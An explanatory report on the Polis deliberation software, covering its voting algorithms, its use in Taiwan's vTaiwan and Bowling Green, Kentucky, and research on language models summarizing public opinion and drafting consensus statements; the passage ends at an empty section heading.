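# Polis and the use of large language models in large-scale public deliberation

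## How Polis works and what its use in Taiwan and elsewhere has shown

Polis is open-source software for consulting large groups of people on an open question. Participants write short statements, vote on each other's statements, and can see a map of where they agree and disagree. Colin Megill and a few friends in Seattle began building it in 2012, after the Occupy Wall Street protests and the Arab Spring, and a nonprofit called the Computational Democracy Project now maintains it. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation, the developers released the code under an open licence in 2016 after requests from the Taiwanese government.

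Polis borrows from opinion polls, which reach many people but cover only the questions the pollster thought to ask, and from focus groups, which let people raise their own concerns but include only a handful at a time. It lets thousands of participants contribute questions as they answer the questionnaire.

### One conversation from start to finish

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the whole procedure in *Polis*. All but one of them worked for the company that first built the software. An organizer starts by posting a prompt. A broad prompt such as "What problems are you facing?" works well, but "Should we ban all guns?" works badly because it leads participants and allows only one line of disagreement. The organizer then adds some seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on.

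Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Anyone can add a statement for others to vote on, but participants cannot reply to each other. Audrey Tang, a programmer who later became Taiwan's digital minister, has argued that the lack of a reply button removes most of the motive for trolling. Moderators can approve each new statement before it appears, or remove abusive and irrelevant ones afterwards.

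Polis records the votes in a table called the vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree counts as 1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty because few people vote on every statement, so the software fills each gap with the average of the votes that statement received. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, because so many filled-in averages would bunch these people together in the middle of the map.

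With 200 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 200 dimensions, too many to plot. Polis uses principal component analysis to find the two directions along which participants differ most, and draws a flat map on which people who vote alike sit close together. It then moves people with few votes outwards, multiplying their distance from the centre by the square root of the total number of statements divided by the number they voted on. For someone who has voted on 25 statements out of 100, the distance doubles. The developers call this correction "somewhat ad hoc".

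K-means clustering then divides the map into opinion groups. The method picks a number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its points and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that best combines similarity within groups with distance between them. A new number must score best four times in a row before the display changes, which stops the groups from switching back and forth in the early stages.

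Meanwhile, statement routing determines what each participant sees next. The draw is random but weighted, and a statement's weight is

priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

P(agree) and P(pass) are the estimated shares of voters who agree with the statement or pass on it. E is larger for statements that do more to determine people's positions on the map. N is the number of votes on the statement so far. The last factor starts at 9 for a new statement, falls to 2 after fifteen votes and then approaches 1, so voters see new statements sooner.

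Less obviously, the first factor favors statements with more support. Other things being equal, a statement with 80% support comes up about 64 times as often as one with 10% support, because the formula squares the eightfold difference in support. E partly offsets this for divisive statements, but not for views that few people hold and that have little to do with the main line of division.

At the end, Polis automatically produces a report listing the statements that all groups tended to support and those that best distinguish each group. It picks the distinguishing statements by how much more likely a group's members were than everyone else to vote a given way.

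### The consensus score and whom it protects

To find that shared support, Polis computes a score called group-informed consensus. For each group it estimates the probability that a member agrees with the statement, and then it multiplies the estimates together:

score = product over all groups of (agrees in the group + 1) / (votes in the group + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when a group has not voted yet. Passes count among the votes, so they lower the score. Because the formula multiplies, one unwilling group can sink a statement however large the other groups are. Take a conversation with one group of 900 people and another of 100, in which everyone votes on two statements:

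| | Agree in group of 900 | Agree in group of 100 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 810 (90%) | 10 (10%) | 82% | 811/902 × 11/102 ≈ 0.10 |
| Statement B | 630 (70%) | 70 (70%) | 70% | 631/902 × 71/102 ≈ 0.49 |

A simple majority count ranks A first, but the consensus score ranks B first by a wide margin. This is what the developers mean when they say the metric helps protect against a tyranny of the majority.

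The protection covers only groups that the clustering has found. Suppose that 50 of the 900 are wheelchair users, and that all 50 reject a third statement while the rest of their group and 95 of the other 100 accept it. The score is 851/902 × 96/102, or about 0.89, far above statement B's. Polis draws at most five groups on a two-dimensional map. A minority that is too small to pull a cluster centre towards itself, or whose members otherwise vote like other participants, ends up in a larger group, where its objections lower the score only slightly.

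### Taiwan and the Uber conversation

Polis got its first large test in national policy in Taiwan. In spring 2014, students and activists occupied the parliament for about three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China, a protest that became known as the Sunflower Movement. Volunteers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of programmers and activists, broadcast and documented the occupation. The shaken government wanted a better way to hear from the public. A cabinet minister, Jaclyn Tsai, took the idea to a g0v hackathon, and the volunteers built vTaiwan, a consultation process with four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. vTaiwan used Polis for the opinion stage, and officials met with the people affected afterwards.

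The best-known case concerned UberX, through which drivers carried paying passengers in their private cars. *Sorting a Public*, by Moats and Tseng of the University of Helsinki, reconstructs the conversation day by day from data that a Polis data scientist gave them. On 30 June 2015 a moderator entered the first ten statements, among them "I am a Taxi driver" and a proposal that Uber drivers should have insurance. Official voting ran from 15 July to 14 August. On its *UberX 自用車載客* page, vTaiwan asked people to begin each statement with "I feel" and told them that the system was not there to count heads.

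The organizers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers and bought Facebook advertisements to reach people of both sexes from a mix of regions. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per participant. Small and colleagues report close to 2,000 participants, of whom only about 100 wrote anything. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained in the analysis.

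The software found four opinion groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two by the third, one for Uber and one against. The pro-and-anti axis accounted for 22% of the variance in the votes, and the second axis, which seemed to follow attitudes to regulation, accounted for 6.2%. The map therefore left out more than 70% of the variance.

Both groups agreed that passengers should have insurance and that safety came first. Wording mattered a good deal. The anti-Uber group rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute that taxi service could improve. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), the conversation ended with seven statements that nearly everyone supported, including calls for a fair regulatory regime, registration of private passenger vehicles and drivers' freedom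 to join several fleets. Tang took these statements into face-to-face talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted new rules along those lines.

The dispute continued after this, though most retellings leave that out. *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017), an analysis from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, reports that in December 2016 the legislature raised fines for Uber drivers to the highest in the world. Fortune's *Uber Will Suspend Service in Taiwan* (2017) reported that the company was pulling out after more than $10 million in fines. In April, Fortune (2017) reported that Uber had returned after two months, in partnership with licensed rental car companies. When the transport ministry later proposed changing the rental car rules too, Uber complained in *Service Continues* that drivers, rental firms, customers and platforms had been shut out of the consultation,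 though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The sequence suggests that the 2015 conversation helped to write rules that most participants could accept, but did not settle whether Uber would operate under them.

Moats and Tseng also doubt that the public was as divided as the map suggested. The prompt asked whether UberX must obey the same laws as taxi companies. This invites a yes or no answer, which makes it close to the kind of question that Polis's developers advise against. Moderators deleted or reworded many statements. Many people in the anti-Uber group liked the service and voted for statements in its favour, so the boundary between the groups looks more like a gradient than a line. The two-way split even appeared slightly before the statements turned into arguments for and against the company, so showing people two camps may have encouraged them to join one. Moats and Tseng do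 not claim to have proved this. Their network diagrams leave out negative votes, and they acknowledge that some of the polarization may lie in those votes.

### How often the government acted

The figure that supporters cite most often for vTaiwan as a whole is its own claim that 80% of the 26 cases it had handled by August 2018 had led to "decisive government action". vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* (2023) repeats the percentage for "more than 28 cases" without defining "decisive" or "action". *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter of *Plurality*, which Tang co-wrote, gives the same percentage for "legislative action", a stronger claim.

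The case of online alcohol sales shows why the definition matters. In March 2016 about 450 people used vTaiwan to work on this question, which had been stuck for years. They proposed limiting sales to a few platforms, accepting only credit cards and having buyers collect their orders at convenience stores. By late April the government had put this into a draft bill, but a new administration then took office and withdrew every pending bill, and this one never became law. The case would therefore appear in a count of bills drafted but not in a count of laws passed. Other consultations got further, including one that led to an act allowing small-scale experiments in financial technology.

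Nothing obliged the government to respond. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, told MIT Technology Review that it was "a tiger without teeth". The *Plurality* chapter, though sympathetic to vTaiwan, also lists the lack of a mandate among the reasons for its later difficulties. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* case study instead says that a government unit runs the process and that staff of the responsible agencies have to take part. This probably confuses vTaiwan with its official offshoots. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that has assessed both, describes vTaiwan as the work of a collective of civic hackers and attributes a government role only to a second platform, Join.

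Join is mainly a petition site. It covers far more than technology policy, and about half of Taiwan's population has used it at some point. Once a proposal has 5,000 supporters, an agency that has agreed to take part must answer it point by point. Some Join consultations use Polis. In one, more than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane drunk drivers and sex offenders. They split into three camps, one of which thought caning was too mild. The statements all three camps agreed on were about prevention, such as alcohol locks in cars.

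vTaiwan itself slowed down after 2018. It went through 26 cases in its first three or four years and only a couple more in the next five. Tang, in an interview transcript at archive.tw (2020), said that one case count had "not changed much" and pointed to an internal network of civil servants, modelled on vTaiwan, that had already dealt with 60 cases. Even the size of the public is uncertain. Supporters credit vTaiwan with 200,000 users, but Democracy Technologies, a trade publication, gives the same number for its mailing list.

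The pandemic then ended the face-to-face meetings, and volunteers drifted away. Some came back in 2023 for a project with OpenAI on what the public wants from AI. On its overview page, last updated in December 2023, vTaiwan says it plans to discuss Taiwan's AI legislation. The chat archive of g0v (2024) shows that members were still announcing online meet-ups in March 2024, and that one asked whether the group should help revise the draft passage about vTaiwan in the *Plurality* book. It is unclear whether any ministry has acted on a vTaiwan consultation in 2025 or 2026, and in practice Join has taken over as the main channel.

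### Other governments, and Bowling Green

Polis has been used widely outside Taiwan, but this use is thinly documented. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) counts thousands of conversations linked to policy-making in dozens of countries and lists Taiwan, Singapore and Finland as national adopters. These figures come from the developers themselves and measure use, which is much easier to count than effect. Researchers at the British think tank Demos, who tried Polis in 2020, thought the hard part would be turning the opinions it gathers into policy.

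Most later experiments with language models on Polis data draw on a 2018 exercise in Bowling Green, Kentucky, a town sharply divided over national politics. The Computational Democracy Project and the local newspaper asked residents what should change to make the area a better place to live, work and spend time. About 2,000 of the town's 65,000 residents took part, roughly 3%, compared with the 0.1% to 0.3% that a town of that size might expect in a deliberative exercise. They submitted 896 statements. Opinion groups that disagreed about national questions found common ground on traffic, development, internet access and the accountability of local officials. In 2025 the surrounding county ran a larger exercise in which AI played a bigger role.

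### Why the developers turned to language models

For its first decade, Polis analysed only votes, not language, so it could run in Chinese without adaptation. In 2012 its developers had judged language software too unreliable for short, nuanced texts. Simple statistics also had the advantage that the developers could explain them to the public.

Running a Polis conversation takes a lot of work from its organizers. The automatic report stays close to the raw data, and turning it into something a mayor can use takes dozens of hours per conversation from someone who knows data analysis, can write for the public and understands the local issue. Seed statements also need careful preparation, and they matter because about 90% of participants vote without writing any statements.

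Moderation is even slower, because a moderator has to compare every new statement with all the earlier ones to catch duplicates, and this work grows fastest in the biggest conversations. Moderation also gives the moderator power. The developers report seeing moderators remove reasonable statements because they challenged the prompt's assumptions.

By 2023, large language models looked able to take over part of this work. These are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to write, sort and summarize text on request. In June of that year, Small and colleagues published a paper on what such models could add to Polis. Six of the nine worked at the Computational Democracy Project and three at the AI company Anthropic. They discussed six uses, roughly from the safest to the most speculative: sorting statements into topics, summarizing results, helping moderators, routing statements,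 finding points of consensus and predicting votes that participants had not cast.

They tried several of these with Anthropic's model, Claude, mostly on the Bowling Green data. The first version they used could take in about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, a limit called the context window, so they gave it the statements in batches and merged the results. During the project, Anthropic released a version with room for 100,000 tokens, enough for every Bowling Green statement together with each group's votes, and the summaries became noticeably more specific.

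The paper fairly describes these as pilot experiments. Each organization was assessing its own product, and much of the checking consisted of comparing Claude's output with what the team already knew about Bowling Green. No participant in a live conversation voted on anything Claude had written. The paper explains that such a test would have required building the method into the Polis software first.

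## AI summaries and the minority views they can leave out

### What Claude made of the Bowling Green statements

Small and colleagues started with the task they considered safest, sorting statements into topics. They gave Claude the 2018 Bowling Green statements 50 at a time, asked for the topics in each batch, and then asked it to merge the lists into the smallest set that covered everything. Claude returned 23 topics under five headings, such as "Public Services" and "Economy and Business". The team hadn't asked for two levels but thought they would be useful for reports of varying detail. The topics matched what the team expected from its own analysis of the town. They also stayed largely the same when the prompt changed, though the team didn't test this rigorously.

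The paper's appendix shows that merging topics lost some meaning. Claude first listed weak competition among grocery stores and the legalization of marijuana as separate topics. The final list combined them as "Competition and legalization issues" and no longer named the opioid crisis, which was merged into "Healthcare". This matters little to an analyst who uses topics to find statements, and the paper recommends that people be able to overrule Claude's choices. But if a later summary goes topic by topic, a subject without its own heading is easier to miss.

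For the summaries, the team supplied votes along with the text. Polis had found two opinion groups in the town, which the paper calls Group 0 and Group 1, and Group 0 was the more socially progressive. Claude's early summaries, made from batches, and its later ones, made from the whole conversation at once, are easiest to compare side by side:

| Subject | Claude reading batches | Claude reading everything |
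|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Group 0 mostly disagreed with statements about the opioid crisis; Group 1 was split | Group 0 wanted addiction treated as a health issue; Group 1 leaned towards harsher sentences for drug users |
| Housing | Group 0 agreed more and Group 1 disagreed more; both saw rental properties deteriorating | Group 0 leaned towards affordable housing and reviving neighborhoods; Group 1 towards limiting multi-family buildings |
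| A local "fairness ordinance" | No mention | Group 0 overwhelmingly in favor; Group 1 against |

A reader cannot tell from the early summary whether Group 0 wanted more treatment, wanted tougher policing or thought the problem was exaggerated. The team noticed this and expected better prompts to fix it.

The paper calls the later results "far superior", and on this evidence they were clearly more useful. But the team relied on its own reading here too, and nobody counted how many claims the votes supported. The later test also used a newer model, different prompts and many more statements, so the larger context window may not explain all of the improvement. Some of the added detail was interpretation, such as the remark that Group 1 supported "free market principles". Both versions described only the two groups that Polis had found, so a minority inside either group would appear only if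 Claude happened to pick out its statements.

### Two ways to check a summary

A language model can invent details when it summarizes, and automatic tools for catching this do not always agree with human judges. A political slant in the model's training data can also affect what the summary emphasizes. Omissions are harder to notice than either problem, because someone who reads only the summary has nothing to compare it with.

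Small and colleagues proposed showing summaries to the participants. To keep the task manageable, each person would see something short, such as their own group's view on one topic, and say whether it was right. The developers could use these answers to train the model. In 2023 this was still a plan. The plan depends on people coming back, and those who felt ignored the first time are probably the least likely to do so.

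In their second check, a language model receives the summary and a single statement, and rates how well the summary covers that statement. A 1 means the summary leaves it out entirely, a 3 means something important is missing, and a 5 means all the information is there. The paper demonstrates this on one summary, which a person wrote. The developers imagined an editing screen that would highlight poorly covered statements as the analyst typed.

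This check is useful mainly because it rates each statement individually, and averaging the ratings would lose most of that value. If a summary gets a 4 for 95 statements and a 1 for the five it leaves out, its average is (95 × 4 + 5 × 1) / 100 = 3.85. Another summary, with 85 statements rated 4 and 15 rated 3, has the same average but leaves none out. If the five missing statements are the only ones about wheelchair access, the first summary omits the subject completely, yet its average is only 0.15 points lower than if all 100 statements had been rated 4.

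### How much gets lost

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025) provides much fuller evidence, along with a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions asked whether people were for or against something, such as tariffs or accepting more refugees. The other five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

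Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions, and 4,500 other people judged them. Each rater wrote down their own opinion on the question, then scored a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. This comes close to the participant review that Polis's developers had in mind, except that the raters had not taken part in the original exercise.

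To grade many more summaries than people could read, the researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgments and used it to compare 18 language models. Average scores ran from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 3.4 to 4.0 on the raters' five-point scale. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. This tempers the hope in 2023 that long context windows would improve summaries by letting a model read every statement.

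The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions and examined how well the summaries represented minority views. They identified these views by asking people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans and, separately, by using software to find the opinions whose wording and content were least like the rest. They also ran the software on all ten questions, with randomly chosen opinions as a comparison.

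| Minority opinions | Question | Shortfall in coverage (0 to 1) | Same, in points on the 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identified | Tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.6 |
| Self-identified | AI in people's lives | about 0.02 | about 0.2 |
| Picked by software | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Picked by software | AI in people's lives | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Picked by software | All ten | 0.036 | 0.3 |
| Chosen at random | All ten | 0.001 | under 0.01 |

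All 18 models showed the shortfall across the ten questions, ranging only from 0.031 to 0.040, so switching models would not have solved the problem. The shortfall of a third of a point is an average over everyone in the minority, so even if it looks small, it could hide a few people whom the summary left out altogether.

The people who considered themselves a minority and those the software identified as one were mostly different people, with fewer than one in ten of either set also belonging to the other. Many who considered themselves a minority held common opinions, such as being unsure about tariffs until more data came in. The software picked out someone who used AI to help brew kombucha, which a policy summary can reasonably leave out. It also picked out someone who welcomed tariffs because they restarted conversations about race, an argument that a policymaker would otherwise be unlikely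 to hear. Neither definition captures opinion groups in the Polis sense, or groups such as disabled people or immigrants, so the figures do not measure how AI summaries treat those groups.

The scores also come from a model, DeliberationJudge, whose ratings correlate with human ones at about 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 none. The model may be worse at recognizing an unusual opinion than a common one, even when the summary covers both, which would exaggerate the shortfall. The random comparison does not rule this out.

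General-purpose language models did worse as judges. The researchers gave them the same items and instructions as the human raters, and the correlation between the models' ratings and the human ratings never exceeded 0.4. On how well a summary reflected an opinion, it was about 0.30 to 0.35, so the models' ratings accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the human ones.

This casts doubt on the 1-to-5 check, which relies on much the same kind of judgment. An editor can still use low ratings to decide which statements to check, since a false alarm takes only a moment to read. But the editor would have no reason to check a statement that the model wrongly rates 4, so nobody should use the ratings to certify that a summary is complete.

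The comparison may somewhat understate how well the check works. The 2023 prompt has the model judge whether someone who had read the summary would learn anything new from the statement, which is closer to comparing two texts than to guessing whether a person feels represented. DeliberationBank also has only one human rating for each opinion-summary pair, so it is unclear how closely two people would have agreed. Larger models came closer to the human ratings than very small ones, and newer ones may do better still. Researchers could find out by having participants rate the coverage of their own statements and comparing those ratings with the model's.

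### Tracing a summary back to its sources

Organizers may be able to avoid some of the loss by setting up the task differently. Small and colleagues suggested summarizing each opinion group and each topic separately, which guarantees smaller groups a place in the report. They also suggested having the model cite the statements behind each claim, so that the report could show the votes next to the text. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* recommends building fairness towards minority views into the models and scoring summaries separately for each side of a question.

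*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes StoryBuilder, a system that uses language models to combine several residents' comments into a first-person story, with citations to what each of them wrote. People then review the stories. The citations make invented claims much easier to catch, but they do little to reveal omissions, since a comment that no story uses is never cited. To find omissions, someone has to go through the original comments and check which ones are missing from the stories.

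It is unclear how much of this Polis itself now does. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists it among platforms that use language models to synthesize opinions. Connor (2026), an anthropologist at Leiden University, writes in *Computing consensus* that Polis "does not currently use large language models", though its developers are experimenting with them. Connor contacted the developers but got no reply. The Computational Democracy Project's description of Polis mentions only the automatic report and analysis by data scientists.

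A public copy of the Polis code contains a machine-learning component called Delphi. In *Polis 2.0 Pipeline*, an outside developer runs part of it on a real conversation. A small language model turns each statement into numbers that represent its meaning, and the program groups similar statements at several levels of detail. This is a real change for a system that used to analyze only votes, and it closely resembles Claude's topic sorting in 2023. But the model does not write anything, and the groups in the demonstration have placeholder names instead of topics. Connor and Carnegie Endowment could therefore both be partly right, depending on what counts as using a language model. These sources do not establish whether AI-written reports have become a standard feature of Polis, or since when.

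Connor also gives a reason organizers might want such reports. A Dutch civic association dropped Polis after one trial because its leader saw "no substantive connections" between the statements the software listed as consensus. A language model could easily write a paragraph connecting such statements, but readers would need to know which connections came from the participants and which from the model.

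### Bowling Green plans for 2050

An AI summary of a live Polis conversation did reach local government in 2025, again in Bowling Green. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) projects that the county around the town will grow from about 150,000 people to 233,000 by 2050. The county's chief official, Doug Gorman, had brought together about 100 community leaders to prepare for this growth. According to PBS, Jigsaw, a technology unit within Google, then approached him with a new tool called Sensemaker.

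The conversation, called What Could BG Be?, ran on Polis from 14 February to 17 March 2025 and was about what residents wanted to see over the next 25 years. Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI* reports 7,890 participants, 3,940 ideas and just over a million responses. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* puts the turnout at one in ten Bowling Green residents, but the exercise covered the whole county, and turnout was closer to 5% of the county's population.

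After voting closed, Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini model, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics, measured agreement and wrote the summaries. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* claims that this saved 28 days of work. It adds that 83% of residents surveyed expected the report to lead to a better plan, though this doesn't measure the report's accuracy.

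The published report, What Could BG Be?, states that AI categorized the ideas and wrote the summary. Some of its text has the same weakness as Claude's first attempts. For instance, under "Equity & Inclusion" it lists support for immigrants and refugees as a theme of the conversation but doesn't say whether anyone objected, so readers have to check the votes to find out.

Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reported the most quoted result, that at least 80% of respondents agreed on 2,370 of the ideas, or 60% of the total. This suggests more unity than there was. The average participant responded about 130 times and so saw only about 3% of the ideas, and the average idea received about 260 responses. The 80% can therefore only refer to the people who voted on a given idea. It is also a simple head count, without the protection for smaller groups that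 group-informed consensus provides, so in principle the same fifth of the population could have rejected all 2,370.

Planners later went back to the votes with this sort of problem in mind. *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which prepares the results for the county's next comprehensive plan, uses a "Consensus Index" based on how evenly support or opposition spreads across groups of respondents. The index separates ideas that all groups liked from those that all groups disliked and those that divided them. Residents broadly wanted sidewalks, protected farmland and better-paid jobs. They disliked more billboards along the interstate highway and the idea of branding the town an "AI capital", and they split over fluoride and nuclear energy. Support for bike lanes and trails weakened when they required major tax increases. This helps explain the high agreement elsewhere, since people can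 easily approve of improvements with no stated cost.

The analysis has a methods section but does not identify who screened the ideas before residents voted on them. This is a gap because moderators have so much power in a Polis conversation.

Gorman welcomed the results, telling the Bowling Green Daily News that reuse of the riverfront had received "over 80% positive feedback". The county did not turn the AI report directly into policy. Eight volunteer groups, covering subjects such as housing, public health and tourism, reviewed the feedback during 2025 and combined it with their own ideas. A consultancy, InnoEngine, merged their recommendations into nine priority initiatives, which went to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026.

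Several of the nine initiatives match what residents had asked for, including riverfront development, wider access to healthcare and support for new businesses. But *Community Sentiment Analysis* also ranks traffic among the most immediate concerns and walkability among the clearest priorities in the dataset, and Warren County's short descriptions of the initiatives mention neither. The descriptions do include a convention center, a place on Kentucky's Bourbon Trail and a campaign to tell the region's story. The volunteers may have had good reasons for these choices, but the choices show how much can change between the votes and the plan, even after the AI analysis is finished. The comprehensive plan, which will guide zoning and public investment, is part of the 2027 planning cycle.

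## AI-written statements meant to bridge opinion groups

Summaries are written after voting ends, but Small and colleagues also proposed using a language model during the conversation to write new statements for participants to vote on.

The idea comes from human facilitators, who tell one side what it seems to think, ask whether that is right, and try again until that side feels understood. This is a core technique of Nonviolent Communication, an approach to conflict resolution that influenced the design of Polis. Experienced Polis organizers already do something similar when they add a statement to test a hunch about what the groups have in common. A language model could use statements that all groups support to write others likely to bridge the groups. It could also use the statements popular in one group to try to express that group's outlook. The votes would show whether it had succeeded.

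The paper hypothesizes, but does not test, that with such statements common ground would appear sooner and Polis would sooner be able to predict people's votes from their earlier ones.

### Six statements for Bowling Green

The pilot was much simpler than the proposal. Claude received one paragraph, a summary it had written earlier from a small set of the Bowling Green statements and their overall vote counts. The prompt did not include any residents' statements or votes by group. Asked for new comments likely to get consensus, Claude wrote six.

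One statement was "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community", and another was that access to healthcare and economic opportunity is important for any community. The summary had listed healthcare and economics among the subjects on which views were mixed, so Claude seems to have reached consensus there by writing something so general that hardly anyone could object.

Small and colleagues thought the six had the typical tone and style of real consensus statements, and acknowledged that only a live vote could show whether people would support them. Connor went back to the public data and listed the ten residents' statements with the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement. Four of them, shortened, are:

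| What residents proposed | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the effect on traffic of any new development | 656 | 20 |
| The city utility should sell internet service to homes as well as businesses | 606 | 25 |
| Officials with connections to a project should abstain from voting on it | 509 | 23 |
| Involve more citizens in development, because developers who profit have too much say | 143 | 4 |

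A city council could act on any of these or visibly refuse to, but it would be hard to say what acting on Claude's statements would involve. Each of Claude's six statements is also two sentences long, often with several ideas, although the same paper reports that people tend to choose "pass" when they agree with only part of a statement.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude because the residents' ten statements are the winners among 896, while Claude's six are first drafts that nobody had voted on. In a fairer test, Claude would have written a few hundred statements and residents would have picked the best.

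### Connor's criticism

Connor argues that statements like these create "illusions of consensus", in which a group believes it agrees but has agreed on nothing it could act on. All six of Claude's statements contain "we" or "our", compared with one of the residents' ten. The residents made demands of officials, developers and cable companies, while Claude wrote that "we should advocate" for better planning, which makes the public responsible for the changes it wants. Claude's statements also omit the dispute over who profits from development.

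Much of this follows from the single prompt. The summary listed the subjects people agreed on but not what they agreed on about each, so a human writer could not have inferred the complaint about developers from it either. Connor also points this out, and leaves open whether Claude generally puts citizens' duties ahead of the government's. The model also dates from March 2023, and current models are far more capable. The paper does not report a second attempt with the fuller summaries that the larger context window allowed.

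Connor is less fair to the developers when he writes that they fed the summaries back into Claude instead of having people check them. The experiment did work that way, but the paper also says that its authors intended to have participants review summaries.

Another part of the criticism would apply however good the model was. Connor thinks people produce consensus by arguing with each other, whereas in Polis it is a pattern already present in the votes. The Dutch civic association that gave up on Polis after one trial, in a small city near Amsterdam, held a similar view. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, doubted that "consensus" was the right word for a list of unconnected statements and believed people could reach it only by talking in person. The association also worried about data protection because Polis is American, and it set out to build its own tool.

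That trial did not use a language model, so it is evidence about Polis's lists of popular statements, whether people or language models write them. It is also a single case, and Connor found no other public complaint like it. A list can be useful even if its statements don't form a shared position, since a council can deal with traffic and conflicts of interest separately.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) accepts using AI to find agreement among positions people have written themselves, but warns that using AI to write the consensus may replace their deliberation. By that standard, Polis's existing list is acceptable and Claude's six statements are doubtful.

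I would not conclude from Bowling Green that a search for agreement must remove conflict.

The complaint about developers won 143 of 147 votes because it concerned a conflict between residents and developers, and the opinion groups were on the same side. A model given this statement could reasonably have generated similar ones.

### Whether vagueness wins votes

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, did not find that vague statements attract more support, although they had expected to. Such an effect would make any system that rewards agreement drift towards vague statements. To measure ambiguity, they had language models play people with different viewpoints and judge whether a statement permits each of a set of concrete cases. The more these simulated raters disagreed, the more ambiguous the statement. They then compared ambiguity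 with bridging, defined as the agreement rate in whichever of the two opinion groups liked the statement less.

Vaguer statements did not bridge the groups any better in four Polis conversations, the Taiwanese one on Uber and three from Austria's citizens' assembly on climate. The researchers also examined AI-written statements from a Google DeepMind experiment. As these became vaguer, fewer people agreed strongly and more agreed slightly or were neutral, while disagreement hardly changed.

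This weakens the fear that vague statements will beat specific ones, but it doesn't show that voters will reject the vague ones. Polis may be especially bad at filtering them out, because it records strong and slight agreement as the same vote. The measure is also fairly rough. Its scores correlated at 0.48 with those from human raters on 20 university speech policies, and the researchers did not check it against human raters on the Polis data.

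*Agora* (2026) similarly suggests that a high predicted support score does not guarantee a good statement. In the study, students practised writing consensus statements with AI personas. Those using a reduced version of the tool wrote lower-quality statements than those using the full version, but reached the same predicted support by revising them repeatedly.

### The Habermas Machine

The largest test of AI-written group statements with human participants is DeepMind's experiment, which involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment and the system it tested, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

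In groups of about five, participants each privately wrote a paragraph answering a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these paragraphs. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show. The participants then ranked these drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system revised the statement, and the participants voted again.

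In one experiment, 75 groups compared the system's first statements with those of a human mediator, a member of the public who had received some training and could earn a bonus. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%, a modest lead over an amateur. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better or worse at including the minority's.

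The criticisms led to group statements that gave minority views more weight. Tessler and colleagues used software to place each opinion and group statement on a line from one side of the question to the other. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and the first statements gave their views a proportional weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. People also preferred the revised statements, even in a control experiment where the alternative was a second draft written without the criticisms. However, the measure only shows which side a statement leans towards, and a statement could lean towards the minority without giving the minority's reasons.

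People's own views also shifted, leaving groups more united. The gap between the shares on each side of a question widened by about eight percentage points, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. This shift toward the majority could reflect persuasion or pressure to conform, and these figures are not enough to tell which.

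Tessler and colleagues answer the objection to consensus partly by saying that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews critics who are not satisfied by this answer. One of them, Volpe, argues that Habermas never held that deliberation should be steered towards consensus. The paper concludes that even when people endorse a statement, they must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents them.

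The results do not carry over easily to Polis. The Habermas Machine's statements averaged 126 words, which left room to acknowledge both sides, but Connor gives Polis's limit as 140 characters. The Habermas Machine also had a paragraph from every participant, while most Polis participants write nothing, so a model would have to work from their votes. Because Polis allows no replies, it has no equivalent of the criticism round that gave minorities more weight.

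### One statement for each part of the public

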